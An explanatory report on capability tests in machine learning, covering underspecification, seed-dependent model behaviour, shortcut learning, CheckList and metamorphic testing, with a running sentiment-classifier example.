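# Capability Tests as Partial Specifications for Machine Learning Models

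## Why held-out accuracy does not settle what a model has learned

A capability test is a set of inputs and expected behaviours that checks whether a machine learning model can do one thing its task requires. For example, a model that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative should recognise that "not good" is negative, and a capability test for negation would try the model on many similar sentences. Researchers write such tests because nobody can fully specify what the model should do with every possible review. A collection of tests can serve as a partial specification, which states some of what a model should do and rules out some models without fixing every output.

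Some researchers go further and argue that developers could use the tests to choose between models, or to train them, and that the resulting models would work better on data unlike their training data. That remains a hypothesis. Their argument starts from a weakness in how developers usually score models.

### Training and scoring a model

Ordinary software often comes with a description to check it against. Kästner's textbook *Machine Learning in Production* (2025) contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. The tax function's documentation refers to the part of the US tax code that determines the answer, so a tester can call the function correct or incorrect. The transcriber's documentation can do little more than state the goal of returning the text spoken in the audio file, which leaves open which transcripts are good enough. People use machine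 learning, as Kästner puts it, because they do not know how to specify the function in the first place, so they judge the result by how well it does on average.

The review classifier is in the same position. Suppose an online kitchenware shop has 50,000 old reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The developers pick a formula that takes the text of a review and outputs the probability that the review is positive. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which start at random values, so its outputs are useless at first. The training procedure runs a small batch of reviews through the formula, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. A random number generator determines the starting values and the order of the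 reviews, and the number used to start the generator is called the random seed. Two runs with different seeds use the same data, formula and procedure but end up with different parameters.

A score on the reviews used in training would mean little, because a flexible formula can overfit, or fit the accidents of its sample. *Generalization in neural networks*, a survey (Rohlfs, 2022), describes the usual pattern. As models grow more complex, the error on the training data keeps falling, while the error on new cases falls at first and then rises. The survey gives the example of a spam filter trained on 50 emails. There are 2^50 ways to sort 50 emails into two bins, about a quadrillion, and a model flexible enough to reproduce any of them would get a perfect training score whatever labels the emails carried. So the developers set aside some of the reviews before training, say 5,000 chosen at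 random. The held-out accuracy is the share of these that the finished model gets right.

Because the choice was random, the 5,000 reviews come from the same population as the other 45,000: the same shop, the same products, the same sorts of customer. The population of inputs and labels that the training data comes from is called the training distribution, and the assumption that test cases are independent draws from it is called "iid", for independent and identically distributed. Where the assumption holds, held-out accuracy is an excellent guide. If a model gets 95% of 5,000 reviews right, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.3 percentage points, so the shop can expect close to 95% next month if next month's reviews are like last month's. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a large study mostly from Google, D'Amour, Heller and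 colleagues (2020) describe this as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution.

Then the shop starts selling garden furniture, or licenses its classifier to a hotel chain. The new reviews are out-of-distribution data, meaning they come from a different population. Rohlfs treats this as harder than handling new samples from the old population, because the new cases may combine features that rarely appeared together in training. One of his examples is a picture of a lion on a city block. People recognize the lion at once, but some popular image classifiers get it wrong.

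### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution for reasons that fail outside it. In kitchenware reviews, for example, the word "refund" might appear almost only in complaints. A model that relies on it will score well on those reviews but fail on a hotel review that says the manager refunded the first night without being asked and the staff were lovely. Ignoring the word "not" can also be a shortcut. If most people who dislike a saucepan call it "terrible" or "a waste of money", a model that adds up pleasant and unpleasant words and ignores negations will lose very little accuracy on kitchenware reviews.

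Shortcut learning also occurs in models much larger than the small classifiers in which researchers first described it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines what language models learn in post-training, when developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by training it on curated examples of the behaviour they want. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The model could do the sum, but something in the form of the question triggered a rebuttal. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as an amusing riddle. Murray and colleagues built an automatic search for such failures and found them in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 models. For Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, they traced many of the failures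 to accidental patterns in that data. Because the search is designed to find failures, its hit rates do not measure how often ordinary users would encounter them.

### Structural conflict and underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two explanations for why training would settle on the word "refund" when the reviewer's opinion is also in the text. How much capability tests can help depends a good deal on which explanation applies.

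Sometimes the most accurate model on the training distribution must use a spurious cue, a situation called structural conflict. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, in which case the ink adds information and the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it. The ink would be missing in a clinic that used the model before a doctor had judged the lesion. The kitchenware shop would have the same problem if its staff had read customers' angry emails and then typed "escalated" into the text of those customers' reviews.

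Often, though, there is no such conflict. The words of a review usually show whether the customer was pleased, so a model that tracks opinion could score as high as one that looks for "refund". The two rules nearly always agree in the shop's data. They would disagree on reviews from happy customers who mention a refund, but such reviews are too rare in both the training data and the held-out data to distinguish the rules.

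D'Amour and colleagues call this situation underspecification. Let F be the set of functions the formula can express as its parameters vary, and P the training distribution. The risk of a model f is its expected loss on P, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y its label, and ℓ the loss. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many models with similar, near-optimal risk, and F* is the set of those models. One could define F* as all f in F whose risk is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest achievable, but the paper leaves the tolerance informal and checks in each experiment whether the held-out scores are close together. Training returns one member of F*, and which one depends on things like the random seed, which have nothing to do with customer reviews. So F* may well contain a model that tracks opinion, but the pipeline may return the "refund" model instead, with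 the same score.

In 2001, Breiman described a related idea, the "Rashomon effect", in which several models describe the same data equally well. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) breaks it into three questions: how many near-optimal models exist, how often they disagree on individual inputs, and how often they give the same answer using different features of the input. Held-out accuracy measures none of these. The third is the most troublesome for the shop, since two classifiers could agree on every review it has ever received and still use different rules.

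An old epidemic model with two unknowns illustrates the mechanism. The unknowns are β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only that difference. An infection that lasts one day with β = 1.3 and one that lasts twenty days with β = 0.35 both grow at 0.3 a day, so both fit the early weeks equally well. At the peak, however, the model has about 3% of the population ill at once with the one-day infection and about 58% with the twenty-day infection. D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, changed only the starting value of D, and got forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude. Counting the same early cases more carefully would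 not have helped. Epidemiologists address the problem by also using data on the course of the illness in patients, which help estimate D, and on contacts between people, which help estimate β.

### Retraining with a different seed

If structural conflict in the data forces a shortcut on every accurate model, repeated training runs should show the same defects, whereas under underspecification the data leave open whether a model takes the shortcut, so the runs should differ. To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, usually changing only the seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then compared the models on stress tests, which are inputs designed or selected to probe a particular behaviour. They looked for variation between the models, and would not have counted a drop in accuracy common to all of them as evidence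 of underspecification.

Their image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. They also used 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These all started from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images and differed only in the last stage of training. The stress tests were ImageNet photographs with artificial damage at the highest setting, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar positions and places.

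| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Pixelated | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Low or altered contrast | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Altered brightness | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

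The 50 ResNets have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the standard deviation is 24 times as large, and a model one standard deviation above the mean gets 22.1% right while a model one below gets 17.3%. Held-out accuracy hardly predicted which models would do better. The table also shows that all 50 models fell from about 76% to near 20%, a drop much larger than the differences between them. The underspecification revealed by changing the seed accounts for the scatter around this low average. It is harder to say whether underspecification also accounts for the low average itself, because changing the seed explores only a small part of F*, and a different optimiser or a different way of preparing the images might have reached members of F* that no seed did. D'Amour and colleagues make this point themselves and regard their results as an underestimate.

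Two ResNets picked at random gave different answers on 16% of ImageNet test images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, a bigger model, the figures were 6% and 25%. The BiT models disagreed less on both test sets, but they still disagreed about four times as often on ObjectNet, which is outside their training distribution, as on ImageNet.

The medical experiments are smaller. Ten models graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and differed only in the random starting values of their last training stage. The training images came from four types of camera. On images from a fifth type, the models' scores varied more than on the standard test set, and sampling noise alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.007, though with only 287 images from the new camera). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities matched the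 real frequency of disease) on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration diverged on the fifth. A parallel test with ten dermatology models, scored separately by skin type, gave weaker evidence. The extra variation looked systematic for one skin type (p = 0.03), but chance could explain it for the others tested.

For language, the team pretrained BERT, an influential text model from 2018, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version on each task with 20 different seeds, producing 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The stress test measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this across professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share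 of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy and reliance on gender were only weakly related, with a rank correlation across the models of 0.21 on the similarity task and 0.08 on the pronoun task. A model evidently does not need the stereotype to perform well, but some seeds produced models that used it heavily.

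With the same 100-model design on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, held-out accuracy varied by about one point, while performance on most stress tests varied much more. Held-out accuracy partly predicted performance on misspelled sentences, with a rank correlation of about 0.4, but had almost no correlation with performance on antonyms or on a test that breaks the link between shared words and entailment. Even before fine-tuning, the five pretrained models differed on a benchmark of social stereotypes by more than the gap between the top six systems on its public leaderboard. Twenty sets of word vectors from word2vec, an older method, scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on analogies, but whether they showed a statistically significant racial association often depended on the seed.

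The effect also occurs in linear models. The team fitted 1,000 of them to data on 82,309 British people to predict pressure inside the eye from age, sex, body mass index and genes. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, so each model used a different set of representatives from 129 clusters of variants. The models did about equally well on other British people, but their performance diverged on 14,898 people of other ancestry. A model's rank in one group barely predicted its rank in the other (a correlation of 0.135). In theory, a similar effect can occur in very wide networks with a random first layer. Two such networks can have the same error on the training distribution, yet a small shift of the inputs, tailored to one of them, can triple its error while barely changing the other's.

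The kidney experiment comes closest to showing how someone might intervene. The model predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, from the records of 703,782 patients. Kidney injury was about equally common at all hours in these data, but hospitals took most of the relevant blood samples between midnight and noon, and samples taken later in the day more often came from closely monitored patients. The hour of a blood test is therefore correlated with risk because of the hospital's routine, and this correlation could change if the routine did. The team trained 15 versions of the model, with five seeds for each of three network designs, then shifted the times in the test records and removed lab results not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell, and the gap between the best and worst versions widened, for instance from 1.21 to 1.96 points on early-morning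 records. This overall change is modest, but there was a larger one among individual patients. When the early-morning records were moved to the night-time slot, one model dropped 1,700 warnings and another that differed only in its seed dropped 1,663, but only 646 warnings were dropped by both.

They then trained one version without time stamps. It scored 0.368 on the ordinary test set, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the versions with time stamps. Removing the feature therefore did not reduce held-out performance, as one would expect if the time stamp was only one of several equivalent routes to the same predictions. But the team could still recover the time of day from the new model's internal computations with 85% accuracy, presumably because the pattern of lab tests reveals it. They call the experiment preliminary, and equal accuracy on the ordinary test set does not establish that this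 version would perform any better if the hospital's routine changed.

### Large pretrained models since 2020

BERT and ResNet-50 are small by present standards. Research from 2025 and 2026 partly supports the hope that scale and broad pretraining have since resolved what was undetermined in these models.

Good models now often agree closely on familiar data. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, with five seeds on a set of standard tasks. One task, SST-2, is almost identical to the running example, since it involves sorting snippets of reviews into positive and negative. Average accuracy was 95.7%, and any two runs gave the same label 98.1% of the time. The runs would have disagreed on about 8% of the snippets if their errors had been independent, but they disagreed on only 2%, so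 they mostly made the same mistakes. Agreement fell to 72% on a harder entailment task, but accuracy there also varied widely between runs, so those models were not equally good to begin with. These results all come from data in the training distribution, where theory gives no reason to expect trouble.

Pretraining from scratch gives similar results, with looser agreement between runs. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was largely stable across seeds, apart from two outlying runs at the largest size. Agreement on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger models may converge further. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and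 Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word. The larger models became more similar again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement was least reliable on rare words and content words, which is a little worrying because held-out averages give unusual inputs the least weight.

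The 2020 pattern has reappeared off the training distribution in a recent and quite different system. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser six times with different random seeds on 460 hours of clean audiobook speech. The recogniser was built around a language model of about two billion parameters. On held-out audiobooks, the six runs differed by 0.04 points of word error rate, roughly the percentage of words a system gets wrong. On Common Voice, a separate speech collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the run with the best held-out score did worst. All six runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed could act only through details such as the order of the training examples. With an eight-billion-parameter version and three seeds, the runs differed by 0.06 points on held-out audiobooks and 2.66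 points on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues also tried to eliminate the variation, which they measured through the gaps in error rate between demographic groups. Going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech made the gaps depend more on the seed, and training for three passes over the data instead of one did not help either. Adding more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, made the gaps depend considerably less on the seed but did not remove the dependence. The study could not cleanly separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Still, the results fit the theory, under which more data of the same kind should do little to distinguish rules that agree on that kind of data.

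Scale seems to help by raising the odds of a successful training run. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clumps, networks that had found a rule that extends to longer numbers and networks that had not, with few in between. Larger networks landed in the successful clump more often. The team then scrambled the final layers of two of the smaller models in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models, using 80 different seeds, and continued training them on news text mixed with some multiple-choice questions. With about one question in ten documents, the half-billion-parameter model's results again fell into two clumps, mainly according to whether it had learned to answer in the required format. The 1.5-billion-parameter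 model learned the format every time. In the model family that van der Wal and colleagues retrained, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ties such sudden successes to the point in training when a network acquires the attention patterns that a task depends on.

Two further results concern related questions. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), eight language models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments performed almost identically on the training distribution but differed widely on 18 unseen experiments. The models differed in size and the larger ones transferred better, so the seed did not cause the spread. Even so, performance on the training distribution no longer showed which model to prefer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter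 model differed in accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than any change to the data or the recipe had produced, while the length of the models' written reasoning stayed fairly steady. Runs that far apart in accuracy do not belong to one F*, but they show that the seed still matters at that size.

No one has run the same experiment on a frontier model. Retraining one from scratch a few dozen times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues scrambled final layers instead. Murray and colleagues found failures in frontier assistants, but they tested single released models, so we can't tell whether another seed would have avoided those failures.

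### Choosing among equals

If F* contains many models that behave differently where it matters, choosing among them requires a criterion other than held-out accuracy. By default, the random seed determines which model is chosen. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers should instead use knowledge about the application, as epidemiologists use what they know about the course of an infection. They add that where underspecification is the main obstacle, a constraint that narrows F* should not reduce held-out accuracy, because every model in F* already scores well. Under structural conflict, the constraint does reduce accuracy, and someone has to decide how much to give up.

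Averaging the models' predictions is a popular way to avoid choosing among them. With the 50 ResNets, it improved accuracy on ordinary photographs, as it usually does, and on damaged ones. On the pixelated images, however, even the average of all 50 was less accurate than the best single model. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the single model, which was picked as the best using those same images, but it shows that a vote among models with different rules need not favour the right rule.

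Any particular criterion may still select a poor model. F* may contain no model that behaves as the developers want, or it may contain one that no training run ever finds. A criterion can also fail to do what it was meant to do. Removing the time stamps from the kidney data, for example, would not have stopped a model from working out the hour. And a model that does well on one stress test may do no better than other equally accurate models on the next. The experiments of D'Amour and colleagues establish that equally accurate models differ, but they did not test whether models selected by a criterion of this kind do better in a real deployment. The kitchenware shop has good reason to try all ten of its 95%-accurate classifiers on "not good" before it picks one, but it would need a separate test to find out whether the one that passes also understands a hotel guest who is delighted with a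 refund.

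## What a capability test specifies

To compare its ten classifiers on negation, the kitchenware shop needs a fixed set of inputs and a rule for which answers are right. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) defines a test case as a pair (X, b), where X is a list of one or more inputs and b is an expectation function. The function takes the model's predictions for all the inputs in X and returns 1 if the model behaves as expected and 0 otherwise. Each prediction is the set of probabilities the model gives to the labels, such as 0.2 for positive and 0.8 for negative. Since b depends only on predictions, developers can run the same test on a model they trained and on one they rent from another company.

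Cases that check the same narrow behaviour make up a functionality, such as "a negated positive statement is negative". Related functionalities make up a functionality class, such as negation. The pass rate of a functionality F is the share of its cases on which b returns 1:

s_F = (1/|F|) Σ b(Ŷ)

Here |F| is the number of cases, Ŷ is the model's predictions on one case, and the sum is over all cases. The failure rate is 1 − s_F. A classifier that gets 51 of 60 negated sentences right has a pass rate of 85% and a failure rate of 15%.

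### Three types of test

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, sorted capability tests into three types, each with its own kind of expectation function.

In a minimum functionality test, X contains a single input x with a known label y, and

b = 1 if argmax ŷ = y

where ŷ is the prediction for x and argmax picks out the label with the highest probability. The shop's developers might write "I didn't love the kettle" and label it negative. With three ways of negating, four verbs of approval and five products, the same pattern gives them 60 sentences. They keep the sentences simple on purpose. If a classifier gets "I didn't love the kettle" wrong, there is little in the sentence besides the negation that could have caused the mistake.

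In an invariance test, X contains an original input x₀ and altered versions x₁, …, x_k, and the alteration should make no difference to the label:

b = 1 if argmax ŷ₀ = argmax ŷᵢ for every i from 1 to k

One test case might consist of the review "Delivery to Leeds took three weeks and the kettle leaks" and two copies that replace Leeds with Bristol and Cardiff. If the classifier's probabilities of a positive review are 0.08, 0.11 and 0.56, the Cardiff version gets a different label, so the whole case fails. Ribeiro and colleagues used a looser rule: a model fails only if the label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1. A move from 0.49 to 0.52 would pass under their rule but fail under the formula above.

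In a directional expectation test, the alteration should push the prediction a known way. A comparison function δ returns 1 if a pair of predictions is in the right order, and

b = 1 if δ(ŷ₀, ŷᵢ) = 1 for every i from 1 to k

The developers might add "The lid cracked within a week" to existing reviews. If p(x) is the probability that review x is positive, a suitable δ returns 1 when p(xᵢ) ≤ p(x₀) + 0.1, where x₀ is the original review and xᵢ is the review with the added sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues used the same tolerance of 0.1 before counting a change in the wrong direction as a failure. A review whose probability goes from 0.90 to 0.60 passes, and one whose probability goes from 0.30 to 0.45 fails. A review that stays at 0.90 also passes, because this δ only rules out rises of more than 0.1.

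Only the minimum functionality test needs labels. The shop can run the other two on any reviews it has, even ones nobody has read, because those tests compare the model's predictions with one another.

### Metamorphic relations

Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, an older method in software engineering. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed it for programs whose output nobody can easily check. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, a and c, in a network. If the network is large and the program reports a distance of 34, a tester has no practical way to tell whether a shorter path exists. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal that from c to a, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the answers differ, the program has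 a fault, even though the tester still does not know the right distance.

Engineers call a rule of this kind a metamorphic relation. Kästner's textbook writes it in the general form

h(f(x)) = f(g(x)) for all x

where f is the model, g changes the input, and h states what the change should do to the output. For the place names, g replaces one town with another and h leaves the output alone, so the relation becomes f(x) = f(g(x)). For a rule that negation reverses the sentiment, g turns "is" into "is not" and h(y) = 1 − y. If the classifier gives "The pan is good" a probability of 0.9, it should then give "The pan is not good" 0.1.

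This equation does not quite cover the directional test. "Adding a complaint should not make the review more positive" is an inequality, f(g(x)) ≤ f(x), and no function h can turn it into an equation, because many different outputs satisfy it. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use a broader definition that does cover it. A metamorphic relation in their sense is an implication

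Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

so that whenever the inputs stand in the relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in the relation Rₒ. They collected 191 such relations from 44 papers on language tasks, 32 of them for sentiment analysis. The commonest output relation is equivalence, and the second commonest is simply that the outputs should differ.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a developer defines a relation once and can then apply it to millions of inputs without paying anyone to label them.

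Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, classify such rules by k, the number of times the model must be run to check a single case. A minimum functionality test has k = 1, and a test that compares a pair of reviews has k = 2. Their test for a simulated moon lander has k = 20, because the landings involve chance. It plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier one, and the lander should win at least as often from the easier one. They also wrote a small language, NOMOS, in which a developer states a condition on the inputs, the code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. One example uses hotel reviews with separate boxes for good and bad points. The program appends the complaints from one review to those in another and checks that the model does not rate the second review as more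 positive than before. The model they tested violated all four properties they wrote for hotel reviews.

### CheckList

Researchers had tested models for particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to typing errors, well before 2020. Ribeiro and colleagues offered a general procedure for doing so, called CheckList, and software to go with it. The user draws up a table with capabilities as rows and the three test types as columns, and tries to fill each cell. They suggest ten capabilities to start with, among them vocabulary, negation, robustness to typing errors, fairness, and an understanding of names and of the order of events. (How developers find further capabilities and produce the test sentences is a subject of its own.)

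They tried the procedure on the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates as percentages.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: plainly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
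| Invariance: change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Minimum functionality: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Minimum functionality: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Minimum functionality: a past opinion against a present one | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |

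These systems are old, and the figures don't measure the performance of what the same companies sell now, but they do show how much a good average can conceal. The services had paying customers and regular testing, yet all three got nearly every sentence with the negation at the end wrong. The research models beat the commercial ones on most tests that did not require a neutral answer. They did very badly on neutral sentences, which is unsurprising because their training data had only two labels.

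Two further studies looked at whether the procedure helps people find faults. In the first, the team behind Microsoft's service spent about five hours with CheckList. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and other known difficulties. They thought of roughly 30 tests, had time to run about 20, and found many faults they had not known about. Some of the tests they thought of covered things that were new to the researchers, such as opinions inside hashtags ("#IHateYou") and negation without a negative word ("I wish it was good").

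In the second study, a controlled comparison, eighteen people with some experience of language models each had two hours to test a BERT model that detects whether two questions are duplicates. Six worked unaided, six received descriptions of the capabilities, and six received both the descriptions and the template software.

| Average per person | Unaided | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
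| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults rated worth fixing or worse | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list of capabilities accounts for most of the gain. Templates increased the number of test cases about fortyfold but raised the number of serious faults found only from 5.5 to 6.2, a difference too small to trust with six people in each group. Participants rated the severity of the faults they found themselves, though another person who rated them later gave nearly identical totals. Neither study measured whether the models improved.

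### Why the specification is partial

Ribeiro and colleagues presented CheckList as a way to find faults. Kästner's textbook describes the tested behaviours as partial specifications of what a model should learn, and the tests as a way to encode domain knowledge. On this view, the negation test encodes something the shop's developers know about English but their 50,000 labelled reviews show only weakly. Kästner also suggests that such tests might lead to models that generalise better, but that hypothesis needs a separate argument.

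Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, had already given "partial specification" a formal meaning. They were adapting a safety standard for cars that assumes every component has a written specification, which nobody can supply in full for a program that recognises pedestrians. They write a specification S as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the input together with the output. A function F satisfies S if

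for every input I: if I satisfies pre_S, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post_S

A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial specification allows one or more. For example, the requirement "Adding a complaint must not make a review more positive" is partial because it does not determine the label of any review.

With N possible reviews and two labels, there are 2^N possible classifiers. A minimum functionality test fixes the label of one review, which eliminates half of them. An invariance test requires two reviews to have the same label, which also eliminates half, since it allows two of the four ways to label the pair. A directional test eliminates a quarter, since it rules out only the case where the original review is negative and the version with an added complaint is positive. After a thousand minimum functionality tests on different reviews, 2^(N−1000)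 classifiers remain, which is still a huge number for any realistic N. A thousand tests are therefore worth running only if models that handle the tested sentences also tend to handle similar ones, and developers have to find that out by experiment.

A test's cases also cover only part of the rule they stand for. Salay and Czarnecki's condition begins "for every input", and they value partial specifications because a rule can cover infinitely many inputs, while a dataset cannot. "Negated praise is negative" is such a rule, and the shop's 60 sentences are only a sample of what it covers. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls a metamorphic relation a "necessary property" of the function. This means that a correct model satisfies the relation, but a model that satisfies it may still be wrong. A model that passes on a sample may not even satisfy the relation.

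It is hard to write down the rule itself and check it directly, because of what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They consider the condition that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian. A computer that receives only pixels would then need definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to specify as "pedestrian". Similarly, a rule about negated praise would need a definition of praise. The shop's developers avoid the problem by building sentences that any English speaker would recognise as negated praise, but their test covers only the sentences they thought to build.

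### One violation or a failure rate

In ordinary software, one violation is enough to establish a fault, even if the program handles other inputs correctly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up a number in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It correctly returns position 6 for 25, but for 18 and 40 it reports that the number is not in the list, because one line skips an entry whenever the search moves to the upper half.

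*Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) argues that capabilities work differently from software specifications. Developers derive a model from examples and expect occasional mistakes, so they measure the degree to which it has a capability. The paper calls a capability a "soft lower bound specification". One way to state the contrast exactly is in terms of the failure rate r on a test. A software specification requires r = 0, while a soft lower bound requires r ≤ τ for some tolerance τ. Developers have to set the tolerance based on the application. A shop might accept a 5% failure rate on negation, but the maker of a pedestrian detector could hardly accept the same rate for people in wheelchairs. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Kästner's course Machine Learning in Production, likewise describes capabilities as partial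 specifications that nobody expects to always hold.

A second reason to tolerate some violations is that the test itself may be wrong. Cho and colleagues applied 36 relations to three large language models, including a version of GPT-4, in about 560,000 tests. The average failure rate was 18%. They examined 937 of the violations by hand and judged only about 60% to be real faults. The rest were false alarms, where, for example, an automatic paraphrase had changed the meaning or two differently worded answers were both acceptable. Terragni notes that older language models produced false alarms at a comparable rate, so the ambiguity of language seems to be the main cause. If the 937 violations were typical, the true failure rate might be closer to 11%.

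A test's failure rate depends on which sentences the developer chose to write, so it is not the probability that the model will fail in use. Suppose the shop's template has ten expressions of negation and the classifier misreads only "hardly", but does so every time. The 10% failure rate then comes from a consistent fault, which a programmer would call a bug, rather than from occasional random errors. Ribeiro and colleagues found a more striking case in a model that answers questions about short texts. When told that John is not a doctor and Mary is, and asked who is a doctor, the model named the man in 89.1% of tests with names like these. When the sexes were reversed, it failed in only 3.2%. A test that mixed the two cases equally would have had a failure rate of about 46%, which would have hidden the difference between them.

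Greer (2022), in *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models*, objects more broadly to treating testing as an estimate of how likely a model is to err on some reference dataset. A capability test that produces only one percentage is open to this objection. The practical remedy is to keep the soft threshold for deciding whether a model is good enough, and to read each failure for signs of a rule behind it.

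### Slices, benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

A slice is a subset of existing data, such as all held-out reviews that contain "not". A model can score well on that slice without handling negation correctly, because other words in a real sentence usually indicate the opinion, as in the saucepan complaints. Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT and RoBERTa were right on 91.5% and 93.9% of the film-review sentences that contained negation, yet both failed simple negation tests.

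Slices can also be too broad. When Yang and colleagues selected product reviews containing "not" or "n't", they got 51.6% of the data, and accuracy on half of all reviews is close to accuracy on all of them. A slice can still serve as a capability test if a model without the capability would get its inputs wrong.

A benchmark score usually combines many abilities in one number so that people can rank models. Benchmark inputs often keep the proportions in which they were found, whereas a person writing a capability test can include 60 sentences about a construction that appears in one review in a thousand. Luz de Araujo and Roth compute an average pass rate over a whole test suite, which makes the suite something like a benchmark, but they also report each functionality separately because the average doesn't show which ones a model fails.

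A capability test in this report checks for ordinary competence that the developers want, and a few successes prove little. A classifier that interprets "not good" correctly one time in five does not have the capability the shop needs. In discussions of AI safety, "capability" often means power, as when a company evaluates whether its model can break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. Those evaluators try hard to get the model's best performance, and even a few successes may cause concern.

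### What unwanted models can still pass

A classifier that labels every review negative would pass all of the developers' tests. It passes every invariance test because its answer never changes, and it passes the directional test with the cracked lid because adding a complaint never makes its answer more positive. It also passes all 60 minimum functionality tests for negated praise, since the right answer to each is "negative". The developers wanted a model that reads a review and ignores only irrelevant details, but their tests don't require the model to use the review's content at all.

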